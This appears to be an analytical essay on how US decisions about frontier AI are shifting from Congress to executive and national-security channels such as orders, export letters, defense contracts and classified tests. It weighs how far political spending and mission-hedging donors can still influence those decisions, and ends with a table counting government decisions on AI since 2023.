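# AI decisions in executive and national-security channels, and how far political spending can reach them

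## The ways a government decides about AI, and the ways money tries to influence it

Political spending on artificial intelligence (AI) is money that people, companies and foundations spend to influence government decisions about the technology. It pays for lobbyists, election advertising, advocacy groups and gifts to politicians. Most of the documented spending takes place in the United States, where the leading AI developers are. Congress is the best-known target, but the executive branch makes many US decisions about AI. Presidents sign executive orders, the Commerce Department restricts exports, the Pentagon writes contracts, and intelligence agencies run tests whose results stay secret.

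A safety donor is a person or foundation that gives money to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. A donor who expects fast progress, in which AI capabilities change substantially in the time it takes to pass an ordinary law, needs to know whether political spending would still affect the decisions that matter. If it would, the donor has reason to build political influence now and keep money ready. Otherwise, the same money probably does more good in technical research.

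### The channels

A channel is a route by which a government makes a decision. Most US federal decisions about AI go through seven channels, which differ considerably in speed, visibility and how easy their decisions are to reverse.

| Channel | Usual time | Does the public see it beforehand? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Months to years | Yes: bill texts, most hearings and votes | A later Congress; courts |
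| Executive order | Days to months | Only if the White House chooses, or a draft leaks | Any sitting president; courts; Congress, if it can overcome a veto |
| National security memorandum | Weeks to months | Rarely, and parts may stay secret afterwards | Any sitting president |
| Export-control directive | In force when the company receives the letter | No | Commerce Department; president; courts |
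| Defense contract | Months | Often the call for bids, seldom the negotiated terms | The agency, by termination |
| Classified process | Weeks or months to set up, then unknown | No | The agency; president |
| Agreement between states | Weeks for a joint statement, years for a treaty | Seldom before the text is final | Any party, by withdrawing |

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over a veto. Congress can pass laws only under powers the Constitution gives it, and its power over interstate commerce covers most of what AI companies do. Of the 16,601 measures members introduced in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, 2 percent became law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress*. That count includes resolutions that were never meant to become law, so a bill with serious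 backing has better odds. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws from the 2025 session. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the legislative process as rarely predictable.

Advocates therefore like to attach their text to a bill that Congress has to pass, especially the annual defense authorization act. This route is still slow. Austin Carson, in *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, describes how advocates worked for three years to get a provision on the risks of several language models interacting in military systems into the defense bill. After a bill passes, an agency typically gets another 180 days or a year to study the matter.

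An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, but it must rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes the usual process. An official writes a draft, the White House budget office circulates it to interested agencies, commonly through three drafts and three rounds of comment, and Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal. The president seldom takes part before the end. Presidents can skip these steps without legal consequence, and the duty to publish applies only after signature. A later president can revoke an order. Between 1992 and 2009, four presidents in turn imposed, revoked, restored and again revoked a rule about union notices in federal contractors' workplaces. President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order, signed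 in October 2023, less than fifteen months after it was signed.

A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies. It has the same legal effect as an executive order, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), but no law requires the president to publish it, and the president may classify all or part of it. Biden published almost all of his 25 memoranda. As of October 2025, most of the 36 from Trump's first term were still secret, but he had published all but one from his second. Outsiders can wait years for the secret ones. EPIC obtained a January 2008 cybersecurity directive in June 2014, after nearly five years of litigation. The first memorandum on AI dates from October 2024. Trump replaced it in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*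 (2026), which provides for a classified annex within 90 days.

An export-control directive is a Commerce Department order that bars a named product from reaching foreign persons without a license. The usual instrument is an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a license. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) notes that a letter can cover previously uncontrolled goods, and that the department sometimes sends one before it changes the rule itself, as it did with chip companies in 2022. The likely statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. On June 12, 2026, the department used such a letter to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from two of Anthropic's AI models, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal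 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of that order unprecedented. Its legality is open to doubt because neither the statute nor the regulations establish that answering a user's prompt is an export, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A lawsuit on that point followed within two weeks, when the models were already offline.

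A defense contract can also set policy without a new statute, since a company that wants the sale has to accept the terms. Pentagon officials set those terms, under procurement law and within the money Congress has appropriated. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure, by contract clauses or other means, that no supplier can disable or materially alter an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if military personnel depend on it. Agencies are also to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

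In a classified process, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the evidence, the criteria or the result. Such a process often operates within one of the other channels and takes its legal authority from that channel. For instance, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for classified tests that determine which AI models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes, so the agencies that design the tests in effect decide which models are covered. Congressional committees can ask about the tests in closed sessions.

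Agreements between states take several forms. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Far more often, the president makes an executive agreement, relying on an existing statute or on presidential power alone. A joint statement without legal force needs no one's consent. Diplomats draft these agreements in private. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, so treaties are less permanent than the two-thirds requirement suggests.

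### The forms of political spending

Federal bribery law forbids giving an official something of value in return for an official act, so no form of political spending can lawfully buy a decision. Spending can lawfully pay for work and publicity, and it can give the spender some influence over who holds office. Access to officials often comes with these, though nobody may promise it as part of a bargain over a decision.

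Lobbying is direct contact with officials, or paid work to support that contact, meant to change a government decision. Clients pay for the time of people who know the officials, can draft usable text and can supply evidence when an agency needs more. Lobbyists may contact the White House and the agencies as freely as they may contact Congress. Their public reports name the agencies they contacted, but not the individual officials.

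Gifts to candidates improve a candidate's chance of winning and, in practice, the donor's chance of being heard afterwards. Companies may not make these gifts from their own revenue, so they work through political action committees (PACs), which collect money and pass it on to candidates. PACs may not take money from federal contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*. That rule applies to an AI developer with a Pentagon contract, though its executives may still give their own money.

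A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It typically buys ads urging voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. Candidates may not direct that spending, and even an ad made at a candidate's suggestion counts as forbidden coordination, according to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*. Super PACs must report their donors. But when a donor is an organization, the original source of the money may stay hidden, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes.

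Advocacy nonprofits are often that intermediate organization. Groups that US tax law treats as social welfare organizations may lobby without limit and may spend on elections, as long as elections are not their main purpose. They can usually keep their donors' names private. Ordinary charities may do only limited lobbying and may not take sides in an election, but they can publish research, brief officials and train people who later take government jobs.

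Gifts to presidential committees pay for ceremonies and buildings, such as a president's inauguration or presidential library. A donor can lawfully receive invitations and recognition, and may hope for goodwill. These gifts deserve separate attention because the president they honor decides, or can overrule, nearly everything in six of the seven channels. Gifts to congressional candidates affect those six channels only indirectly, through who sits in Congress and what Congress then does. Super PACs can have a more direct effect because they may also spend on presidential elections, and so help decide who controls the six channels.

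### Reach

To compare spending across channels one needs a common measure. Reach is the change in the probability of a preferred decision that a given sum of political spending buys in a given channel:

reach = P(preferred decision, with the spending) − P(preferred decision, without it)

To use invented figures, if two million dollars of lobbying would raise the chance that a bill includes a testing requirement from 10 to 13 percent, the reach of that sum in that channel is three percentage points. The probability without the money is the hard one to estimate, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. In Carson's story, for example, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, already had a program on the subject when the defense provision finally passed. Carson credits the three years of pressure, which may be right, but DARPA had never told the advocates about its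 plans and might have started the program anyway.

Political spending can probably influence some channels more than others. Spenders need to know whom to influence and have enough warning to act. With a bill, they have 535 members of Congress to target, a published text and a calendar, but opponents have the same advantages, and there are many points at which somebody can stop the bill. An export-control letter is written by a handful of officials and arrives unannounced. Persuading one official may be enough for those who can get a meeting, while everyone else has almost no influence. Secrecy makes influence harder still, because advocates who cannot see the criteria do not know which arguments would matter.

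Trying to direct an agency through legislation can also provoke its opposition. An early version of the provision that Carson describes named DARPA as the responsible agency and was close to passing until DARPA took offense at being told what to study.

Spending also isn't worthwhile just because it can strongly influence a decision. Raising the chance of a statute that stays in force for decades by three percentage points is worth more than doing the same for an order that the next president revokes, unless the order governs the few months when the important choices are made. If AI progresses quickly, that may well be the usual situation.

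### Mission hedging

Donors who expect fast progress also have to decide when to spend, and some invest with that in mind. Mission hedging means holding assets that rise in value when the problem a donor works on gets worse. A safety donor might hold shares in AI companies, for example, to have more to give if AI progress is fast. The idea comes from Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Its standard example is a foundation against lung cancer that buys tobacco stock. Hauke Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* extends the idea to other causes and names AI safety as one of the two most promising.

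In Roth Tran's model a foundation chooses its investments, a shock then changes both their value and the size of the problem, and the foundation spends what it has. Shifting a little money from an ordinary asset *k* to a hedge *j* changes the foundation's expected utility, per dollar of endowment, by

Cov(*U*, *r<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>k</sub>*) + E[*U*] × E[*r<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>k</sub>*]

where *U* is the good that one more dollar does and *r* is an asset's return. The second term is the ordinary investor's concern, namely whether the hedge earns more or less on average. The covariance term is positive when the hedge pays off in the same circumstances in which a dollar does the most good. Roth Tran gives the example of a campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit: the more smokers there are, the more people the same budget helps.

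A hedge that pays off when AI progress is fast may not help a political donor, because money may by then have little influence on decisions. Take a donor who thinks fast and slow progress equally likely. An ordinary portfolio will be worth 100 either way, and a hedge will be worth 160 if progress is fast and 40 if it is slow. If a dollar does three times as much good under fast progress as under slow, the hedge is better, with an expected value of 260 against 200. If decisions have moved to channels that money barely reaches, so that a dollar does only half as much good under fast progress, the hedge is worse, with an expected value of 60 against 75. The hedge's average financial return is the same in both cases, and only the good a dollar does under fast progress differs. A donor whose plans are wholly political should therefore hedge only if money's influence on decisions, weighted by the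 stakes, is at least as great under fast progress as under slow.

Writers disagree about whether the conditions hold. *When to diversify?* (2022) considers a donor whose giving becomes more cost-effective with rapid AI progress and finds it plausible to keep 20 percent of the portfolio in AI stocks. Michael Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission-hedge AI progress*, is more skeptical. Dickens found a correlation of only about 0.2 between revenue growth and stock returns across industries, and took 0.5 as the upper limit for a careful hedge on AI progress. At these correlations, a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money usually did better than the hedge. Dickens's data predate the AI boom in share prices, and Dickens admits that the model's account of how much a dollar is worth in each scenario is largely guesswork. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong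 correlation structure?* raises the further worry that AI shares might crash in exactly the worlds where AI goes badly and donations are most needed.

In August 2026 the debate turned to whether money spent late would be useful. The philosopher William MacAskill had made a case for saving money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), replied that the best opportunities would be gone by then, and that funding would be plentiful if things were going well. Political work has a more specific problem. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that organizations need years to earn policymakers' trust, and a large late gift is a poor substitute for those years. A donor who saves money as a hedge would therefore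 also have to pay early for the people who could spend it later.

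## Why fast progress would move decisions out of legislatures

Whether a political donor should hedge on fast progress depends on whether it would move decisions to channels that money barely reaches. Six mechanisms could cause such a move. Three of them, timing, private information and crisis, should matter more the faster AI improves. Two others, the president's freedom to act first and to choose which tool to use, have favored the executive for decades and would do so even if AI stopped improving. The sixth, securitization, depends on how officials see the technology, which can change suddenly.

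### Timing

A law can take so long to pass that the technology has changed by the time it applies. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, tracks this change using the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

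If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> over *T* months. If the newer rate holds, the horizon would double about 6.7 times during a bill that takes 24 months, growing roughly a hundredfold.

| Process | Growth at the older rate (7 months) | Growth at the newer rate (3.6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Agency study, 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
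| Bill, 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error of that size would put the two-year factor between 67 and 170.

The meaning of the horizon is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test tasks are tidier than ordinary work, and models do worse on messy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,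 compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A hundredfold longer horizon on METR's tasks may therefore mean a much smaller change in what models can do at work.

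Even if the hundredfold figure is far too high, models would still improve elevenfold on this measure at the older rate while a two-year bill was pending. A definition of a dangerous model from the first draft would probably be out of date by the time the bill was signed. But a statute that requires outside testing before release, and lets an agency update the tests, ages more slowly than one that fixes a capability threshold. Some bills also take much less than two years. President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bills usually move slowly because members disagree or care more about something else. Fast AI progress therefore gives Congress a good reason to delegate technical details, but Congress still chooses which agency gets them and on what conditions.

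### Private information

Officials can't decide well about models they know little about, and much of the relevant evidence never becomes public. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so a member of Congress who reads the assessment can't see the main grounds for its conclusion.

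Executive agencies can follow AI progress more closely than legislatures can, because they can test models before release and keep secrets. The public may also trust the executive branch more on security matters. In *Sailing the Water's Edge*, Milner and Tingley (2012) asked 2,000 people on an online work platform whether the president or their member of Congress knew more about various tools of foreign policy. They concluded that people think the president knows more only on issues close to national security. If voters see AI as a security issue, a legislator who contradicts the president on it starts at a disadvantage.

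In the Anthropic case, however, the developer held the evidence and decided what to publish. Private information can give power to companies before it gives any to agencies. Congress can narrow the information gap by requiring disclosure, issuing subpoenas or holding closed hearings. Milner and Tingley, interviewed for Princeton SPIA's *Sailing the Water's Edge*, recommend giving key members of Congress real access to intelligence operations. Frazier (2026) notes in *The End of the AI Binary* that by May 2026 Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI and met leaders of the AI companies behind closed doors, but had not passed a law on the release of models.

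### Crisis

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures can't keep pace with emergencies and so hand power to the executive. Two of their main cases are the aftermath of September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress authorized military force within a week of the attacks, and in 2008 it gave the Treasury authority to spend $700 billion about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. Posner and Vermeule think public opinion and elections restrain a modern president far more than law does. If they are right, political donors would still have considerable scope to influence the president through both.

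In the 2008 bailout, Congress delegated a great deal of authority but bargained over the terms. The House voted down the first version, and legislators added oversight bodies and released the money in stages.

In *The Wartime President* (2013), William Howell, Saul Jackman and Jon Rogowski tested whether Congress defers more to presidents during wars. They compared presidents' budget requests with what Congress appropriated, in war and in peace, and examined how members' votes changed when wars began and ended. Congress moved closer to the president's wishes during the Second World War and after September 11, but the Vietnam and Gulf wars had much weaker effects. Howell and his coauthors explain the difference by arguing that presidents care mainly about national outcomes, while members of Congress also care about their districts, so members defer when a war makes the national stakes outweigh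 the local ones.

By that standard, the kind of AI crisis may matter as much as its size. A foreign cyberattack carried out with an American model would raise national stakes and probably strengthen the president. Job losses or anger about data centers would differ from district to district, so members of Congress would have reason to fight over the response.

### The first move

Terry Moe and William Howell describe the president's procedural advantage in *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (1999). A president who acts alone changes the law in force, and opponents then have to change it back. Congress can pass a bill to reverse the order, but the president can veto it. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain the veto, which keeps the order in place even if majorities in both houses oppose it. Courts can strike an order down, but only after somebody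 sues, and they depend on the executive to carry out their rulings.

Presidents had this advantage long before modern AI, so it can't by itself explain a recent shift. Fast progress makes it more valuable because more happens before an order is reversed. Congress can limit the advantage because it controls spending and can attach conditions to bills the president needs. Moving first also helps only a president who wants to act. A president who prefers to leave AI alone can block a statute with the same 34 senators, which leaves no federal decision.

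### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat and is no longer handled through ordinary politics. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe it as a kind of speech act. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or another valued thing, and therefore claims the right to take emergency measures outside the normal rules. They call this a securitizing move. It succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, and many such moves fail.

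Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* (August 2026) gives the fullest account of how this might happen with AI. Leicht starts by observing that modern states don't leave powerful weapons in private hands for long, and that leading models have become capable of serious cyberattacks. Developers can offer only partial assurances, such as that a safeguard will probably hold or that a rival will need some time to copy a model. Intelligence officials and frightened politicians find these inadequate.

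In Leicht's account, government control begins without clear legal authority. Officials tell developers they want a say in important releases. The developers agree, partly because they fear harsher measures and partly because their own products alarm them. The government then formalizes the arrangement. Leicht expects the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications intelligence, to become a center of power because Executive Order 14409 gives it a leading role in defining covered frontier models. Once officials see a model weeks before release, they can delay it by taking longer over the tests, without forbidding anything. In the extreme case, a president could turn a developer into something close to a government body by using export rules and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense.

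Leicht describes the process as a ratchet. Officials react to an incident with a drastic restriction, protests make them soften it, and the softened version stays. Secrecy then protects it from reversal, because an agency with classified evidence can always claim that only it understands the problem. AI is easier to control than the encryption software that governments failed to contain in the 1990s, because it depends on expensive chips, large data centers and investors who need the government's goodwill. Industry may also resist less than expected. Leicht regards Anthropic as the leading developer, unusually concerned with security, and unpopular with the libertarians who would otherwise lead the opposition.

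Leicht's essay covers a few months of events, and officials partly reversed several of the measures it cites. Those partial reversals fit a ratchet, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that companies complained and won. Counting the restrictions still in force a year later would help distinguish the two. The essay also shows that outsiders could still influence these decisions. Small banks worried about cyberattacks drew in the Treasury secretary, while a public campaign by White House adviser David Sacks won only a short delay and a shorter review period. The audience for a securitizing move in AI may be a few senior officials, and whoever has their attention can have considerable influence.

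### Choice of instrument

Presidents can often choose among several foreign policy tools, such as aid, trade measures, sanctions or force. Milner and Tingley argue that presidents have the most freedom to use tools that create few domestic winners and losers and provoke little ideological conflict. Interest groups have little influence over these tools, so presidents are tempted to overuse them. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*, Milner says that domestic forces constrain presidents most on trade agreements, tariffs and economic aid, and that presidents have far more freedom to use military force.

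Milner and Tingley studied 223 House and 208 Senate votes on foreign policy to estimate how much more likely members of the president's party were to vote for a measure when the president had backed it. The effect was larger for military deployments and military aid than for trade, immigration or development aid. In one model of about 80,000 individual House votes, the coefficient on presidential support was 0.68 on security votes and 0.30 on other votes. A larger coefficient means that the president's support went with a larger rise in the chance of a yes vote, though the coefficients are not percentages. Controlling for campaign contributions from political action committees did not change the pattern.

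Their 2015 book adds further tests. According to Hankla's review, a large dataset on lobbying shows that interest groups lobby Congress more on subjects where money or ideology is at stake, such as foreign aid and immigration. Congress also keeps tighter control over the agencies that handle those subjects.

The paper acknowledges important limits in its voting evidence. The evidence identifies the president's influence only on members of the president's own party. Presidents may also back measures they expect to pass. In the analysis of vote margins, the difference between security and other votes disappeared when the outcome measured was simply whether the president had won. Hankla adds that the United States may have the world's most powerful legislature, so the findings may not carry over to other countries.

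The theory has mixed implications for AI. Contract terms and classified test criteria resemble the military tools on which Congress is quiet. Chip export controls are labeled security policy, but they cost identifiable companies billions in sales, which gives those companies a strong reason to lobby. Interest groups remain when a decision moves to the executive, and data on lobbying Congress doesn't measure how hard the same groups lobby the Commerce Department. Presidents can also apply a security label to a tool that interest groups watch closely, which the theory alone would not have predicted. President Trump did this with the tariffs of 2025, which relied on a declared national emergency and needed no vote in Congress.

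### Two forecasts

Two well-known forecasts combined these mechanisms before most of the relevant events. In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up in charge of developing superintelligence. The leading AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected alarm in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and a project under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. The prediction market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* sets checkable conditions for such a project, including moving at least 200 core researchers to a secure location.

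By December 2026, the alarm Aschenbrenner forecast had arrived roughly on time. Frazier dates the change in the White House to May, when officials began to consider reviewing models before release. But the leading developers were still separate, competing companies, and Congress had appropriated nothing on the scale he forecast. His forecast can still come true, since it runs to the end of 2028.

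*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to centralize AI development under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires. The act doesn't supply the trillions of dollars in spending predicted in this scenario, so a president could start such a project alone but would need Congress to pay for it.

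The second forecast, AI 2027, is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model in 2027, and the theft draws the government further into the company's work. The company's executives sign a government contract to stay on good terms with the president. Those events aren't due yet. Reviewers disagree about the scenario's technical forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that the scenario's tasks are more than a hundred times as long as those achieved inside OpenAI and Google at 80 percent reliability. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of research and Naam the length of task a model can be trusted with. In reality, the government became closely involved before any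 such theft, because the models had become dangerous in cyberattacks.

Forecasters disagree widely about where this leads. Participants in a three-hour workshop reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave a central estimate of 34 percent that a government-led project would build the first very advanced AI system, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. They put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 percent if that happened. They thought private development, with the government setting conditions from outside, was more likely than a government-led project.

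### Objections and replies

Visible incidents can push legislatures to act. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate accounting rules, about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In the fictional scenario in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI-related deaths set off protests, and Congress passes a long-debated bill. The bill requires developers to give their model weights to the Department of Energy for security tests, so Congress acts once and an executive agency makes the later decisions. Leicht worries about laws written in haste for this reason, and cites the PATRIOT Act as a warning. Leicht proposes passing a modest statute before the next emergency, with a role for evaluators outside the government. If that is right, money spent on drafting and coalition-building before a crisis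 could still affect the executive decisions that follow it.

Executive power rests largely on statutes, and Frazier objects that no existing law, including the Defense Production Act, lets the president require government approval before an AI model's release. Frazier relies on Justice Jackson's opinion in the 1952 Supreme Court case that struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and Frazier argues that years of hearings without a law give the president no license to act. Jackson's opinion supports that argument less than Frazier suggests. Jackson also described a middle zone, where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, and conceded that congressional inaction there may in practice invite the president to act.

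The steel case shows that courts can act quickly, since the Court ruled less than two months after the seizure. But the steel companies had sued at once. An AI developer that needs contracts, export licenses and official goodwill may prefer to comply, and then no court would decide whether the government had the power to compel it. The legal objection is therefore weaker against the informal requests that Leicht describes than against open compulsion.

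Fast progress also weakens the objection that executive orders are too easy to revoke to be used for important decisions. At the current rate, the time horizon would double about four times even in the short period that President Biden's main AI order was in force. An order could therefore last for as long as its rules matter. Some consequences outlast the order itself, such as signed contracts or the release of a model that anyone can download. Easy revocation is still a serious drawback for rules that must survive several presidents, such as those that set up a permanent regulator.

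A further objection is that talk of security can be a pretext for avoiding regulation altogether. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States and China use the race between the two countries as an argument against safety rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, Meta had spent over $85 million on a campaign through the American Edge Project, whose ads presented AI regulation as helping China. Abiri doubts that giving up safety rules would work, since the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. On this view, securitization leaves AI with fewer rules and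 gives the executive little additional power.

The restrictions of 2026 are hard to explain as a pretext of that kind, because they kept leading companies' own products off the market. But the pretext and the shift to the executive can reinforce each other. If companies use security arguments to stop a statute, they leave the issue open for a president to decide alone later, also citing security. The money they spent to influence Congress would then have helped shift the decision to the executive, which they might regret.

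### What the argument predicts

Each mechanism implies something that an observer could look for in the record.

| Mechanism | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New AI statutes leave technical thresholds to agencies | Congress passes detailed AI rules within months and keeps them current |
| Private information | Officials with early access to models decide, and Congress learns the grounds later or never | Committees get the same evidence and change decisions with it |
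| Crisis | After a serious incident, Congress gives the president most of what the president asks for, especially if the attacker is foreign | Congress rejects or rewrites the request |
| First move | Orders stay in force although majorities in Congress oppose them | Congress or the courts overturn orders quickly |
| Securitization | Companies must ask before they host, release or export advanced models, and softened restrictions stay in place | Officials lift restrictions completely, or civilian agencies take over from intelligence agencies |
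| Choice of instrument | Presidents prefer contracts and classified tests to tools that industry lobbies hard over | Presidents use heavily lobbied tools just as often |

If fast progress is moving AI decisions out of legislatures, the executive's share of important decisions should rise faster in AI than in fields where the technology changes slowly, and it should rise most after jumps in what models can do. A growing number of executive decisions about AI, or a lack of AI statutes, would not be enough to confirm the argument, because a president may be issuing more orders on every subject and Congress passes few laws of any kind.

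## How to check whether AI decisions have moved

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the speed of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. If fast progress moves AI decisions into the executive branch, a count of who has decided what since 2023 should show it, as long as the counter settles the rules before looking at the results.

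### The counting rule

A government decision counts if it changed what a frontier developer (a company that trains the most advanced models) could build, release or sell, or who could use the product. For each decision, whoever is counting records the date, the deciding body, the legal basis, the number of days from trigger to decision, the public notice given and who was heard. It also helps to note whether the decision was binding, meaning it created or removed a duty for a developer, supplier or customer.

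Some cases require judgment about whether to count them. Company promises, such as those seven developers made to the Biden White House in July 2023, don't count. The global chip rule of January 2025 doesn't count either, because the Commerce Department dropped it before companies had to comply. A government request for cooperation isn't binding, but it counts because a developer that refuses may lose official goodwill. The Senate's vote against a pause on state AI laws also counts, even though it left the law unchanged, because it settled whether those laws would continue to apply.

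| Date | Decision | Deciding body and legal basis | Days from trigger | Notice, and who was heard | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 17, 2023 | Tighter limits on chip exports to China | Commerce; Export Control Reform Act | 375 (first chip rule) | No public draft; companies commented on the first rule | Yes |
| Oct. 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110: developers report large training runs and safety tests | Biden; Defense Production Act | 334 (release of ChatGPT) | Announced ahead; companies and advocacy groups | Yes |
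| June 13, 2024 | EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council; EU treaties | 1,149 (first proposal) | Published drafts; anyone who lobbied | Yes |
| Oct. 24, 2024 | First national security memorandum on AI | Biden; constitutional powers | 360 (the order that called for it) | Plan public, text not; mainly agencies | No |
| Jan. 20, 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | Trump; presidential power | 0 (inauguration) | Campaign promise; political allies | Yes |
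| July 1, 2025 | 99–1 vote against a pause on state AI laws | Senate; power to amend bills | 40 (House passage) | Public fight; states, companies, advocates | No |
| July 23, 2025 | Order 14319: agencies buy only "unbiased" models | Trump; procurement powers | No clear trigger | Press reports; unclear | Through contracts |
| Sept. 29, 2025 | California frontier law (SB 53) | State legislature and governor | 365 (veto of a stricter bill) | Hearings; developers, academics, advocates | Yes |
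| Dec. 11, 2025 | Order 14365 against state AI laws | Trump; control of lawsuits and grants | 163 (Senate vote) | Leaked draft; unclear | No |
| Dec. 2025 | New York frontier law (RAISE Act) | State legislature and governor | About 445 (same California veto) | Public bill, private final talks; developers, advocates | Yes |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic named a supply-chain risk | Pentagon; procurement law | Days (failed contract talks) | Public threat; Anthropic | Yes |
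| June 2, 2026 | Order 14409: classified tests, voluntary early access | Trump; existing agency powers | About 30 (White House starts to consider reviews) | Drafts reached the press; industry | No |
| June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11: terms for military and intelligence use of AI | Trump; constitutional powers | No clear trigger | Unclear | Through contracts |
| June 12, 2026 | Foreign nationals barred from two Anthropic models | Commerce; probably Export Control Reform Act | Unclear | None | Yes |
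| Nov. 19, 2026 | Licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | Commerce; Export Control Reform Act | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

### What the count shows

Executive bodies made 11 of these 15 decisions (73 percent) and 8 of the 11 that were binding (also 73 percent). Congress made only one of the 12 US federal decisions, and it was a refusal.

That does not mean the decisions left Congress, which had never controlled frontier models. The executive branch already made all three federal decisions of 2023 and 2024, so its share could not rise.

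The clearer changes are in how quickly decisions come and whom they target. The three executive decisions of 2023 and 2024 came 334 to 375 days after their triggers, about as long as California spent on its law. In 2026 the Pentagon acted within days, and the White House took about a month to produce Order 14409. Two of the five acts of 2026 targeted a single American developer, and none of the earlier ones did. Either faster AI progress or a change of president would explain both changes.

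The days column depends heavily on which event counts as the trigger. Order 14365 came 163 days after the Senate vote, but only 21 days after congressional Republicans tried to put a similar measure into the defense bill on November 20, 2025. Two people filling in the table separately should agree on the triggers first.

### Errors in the count

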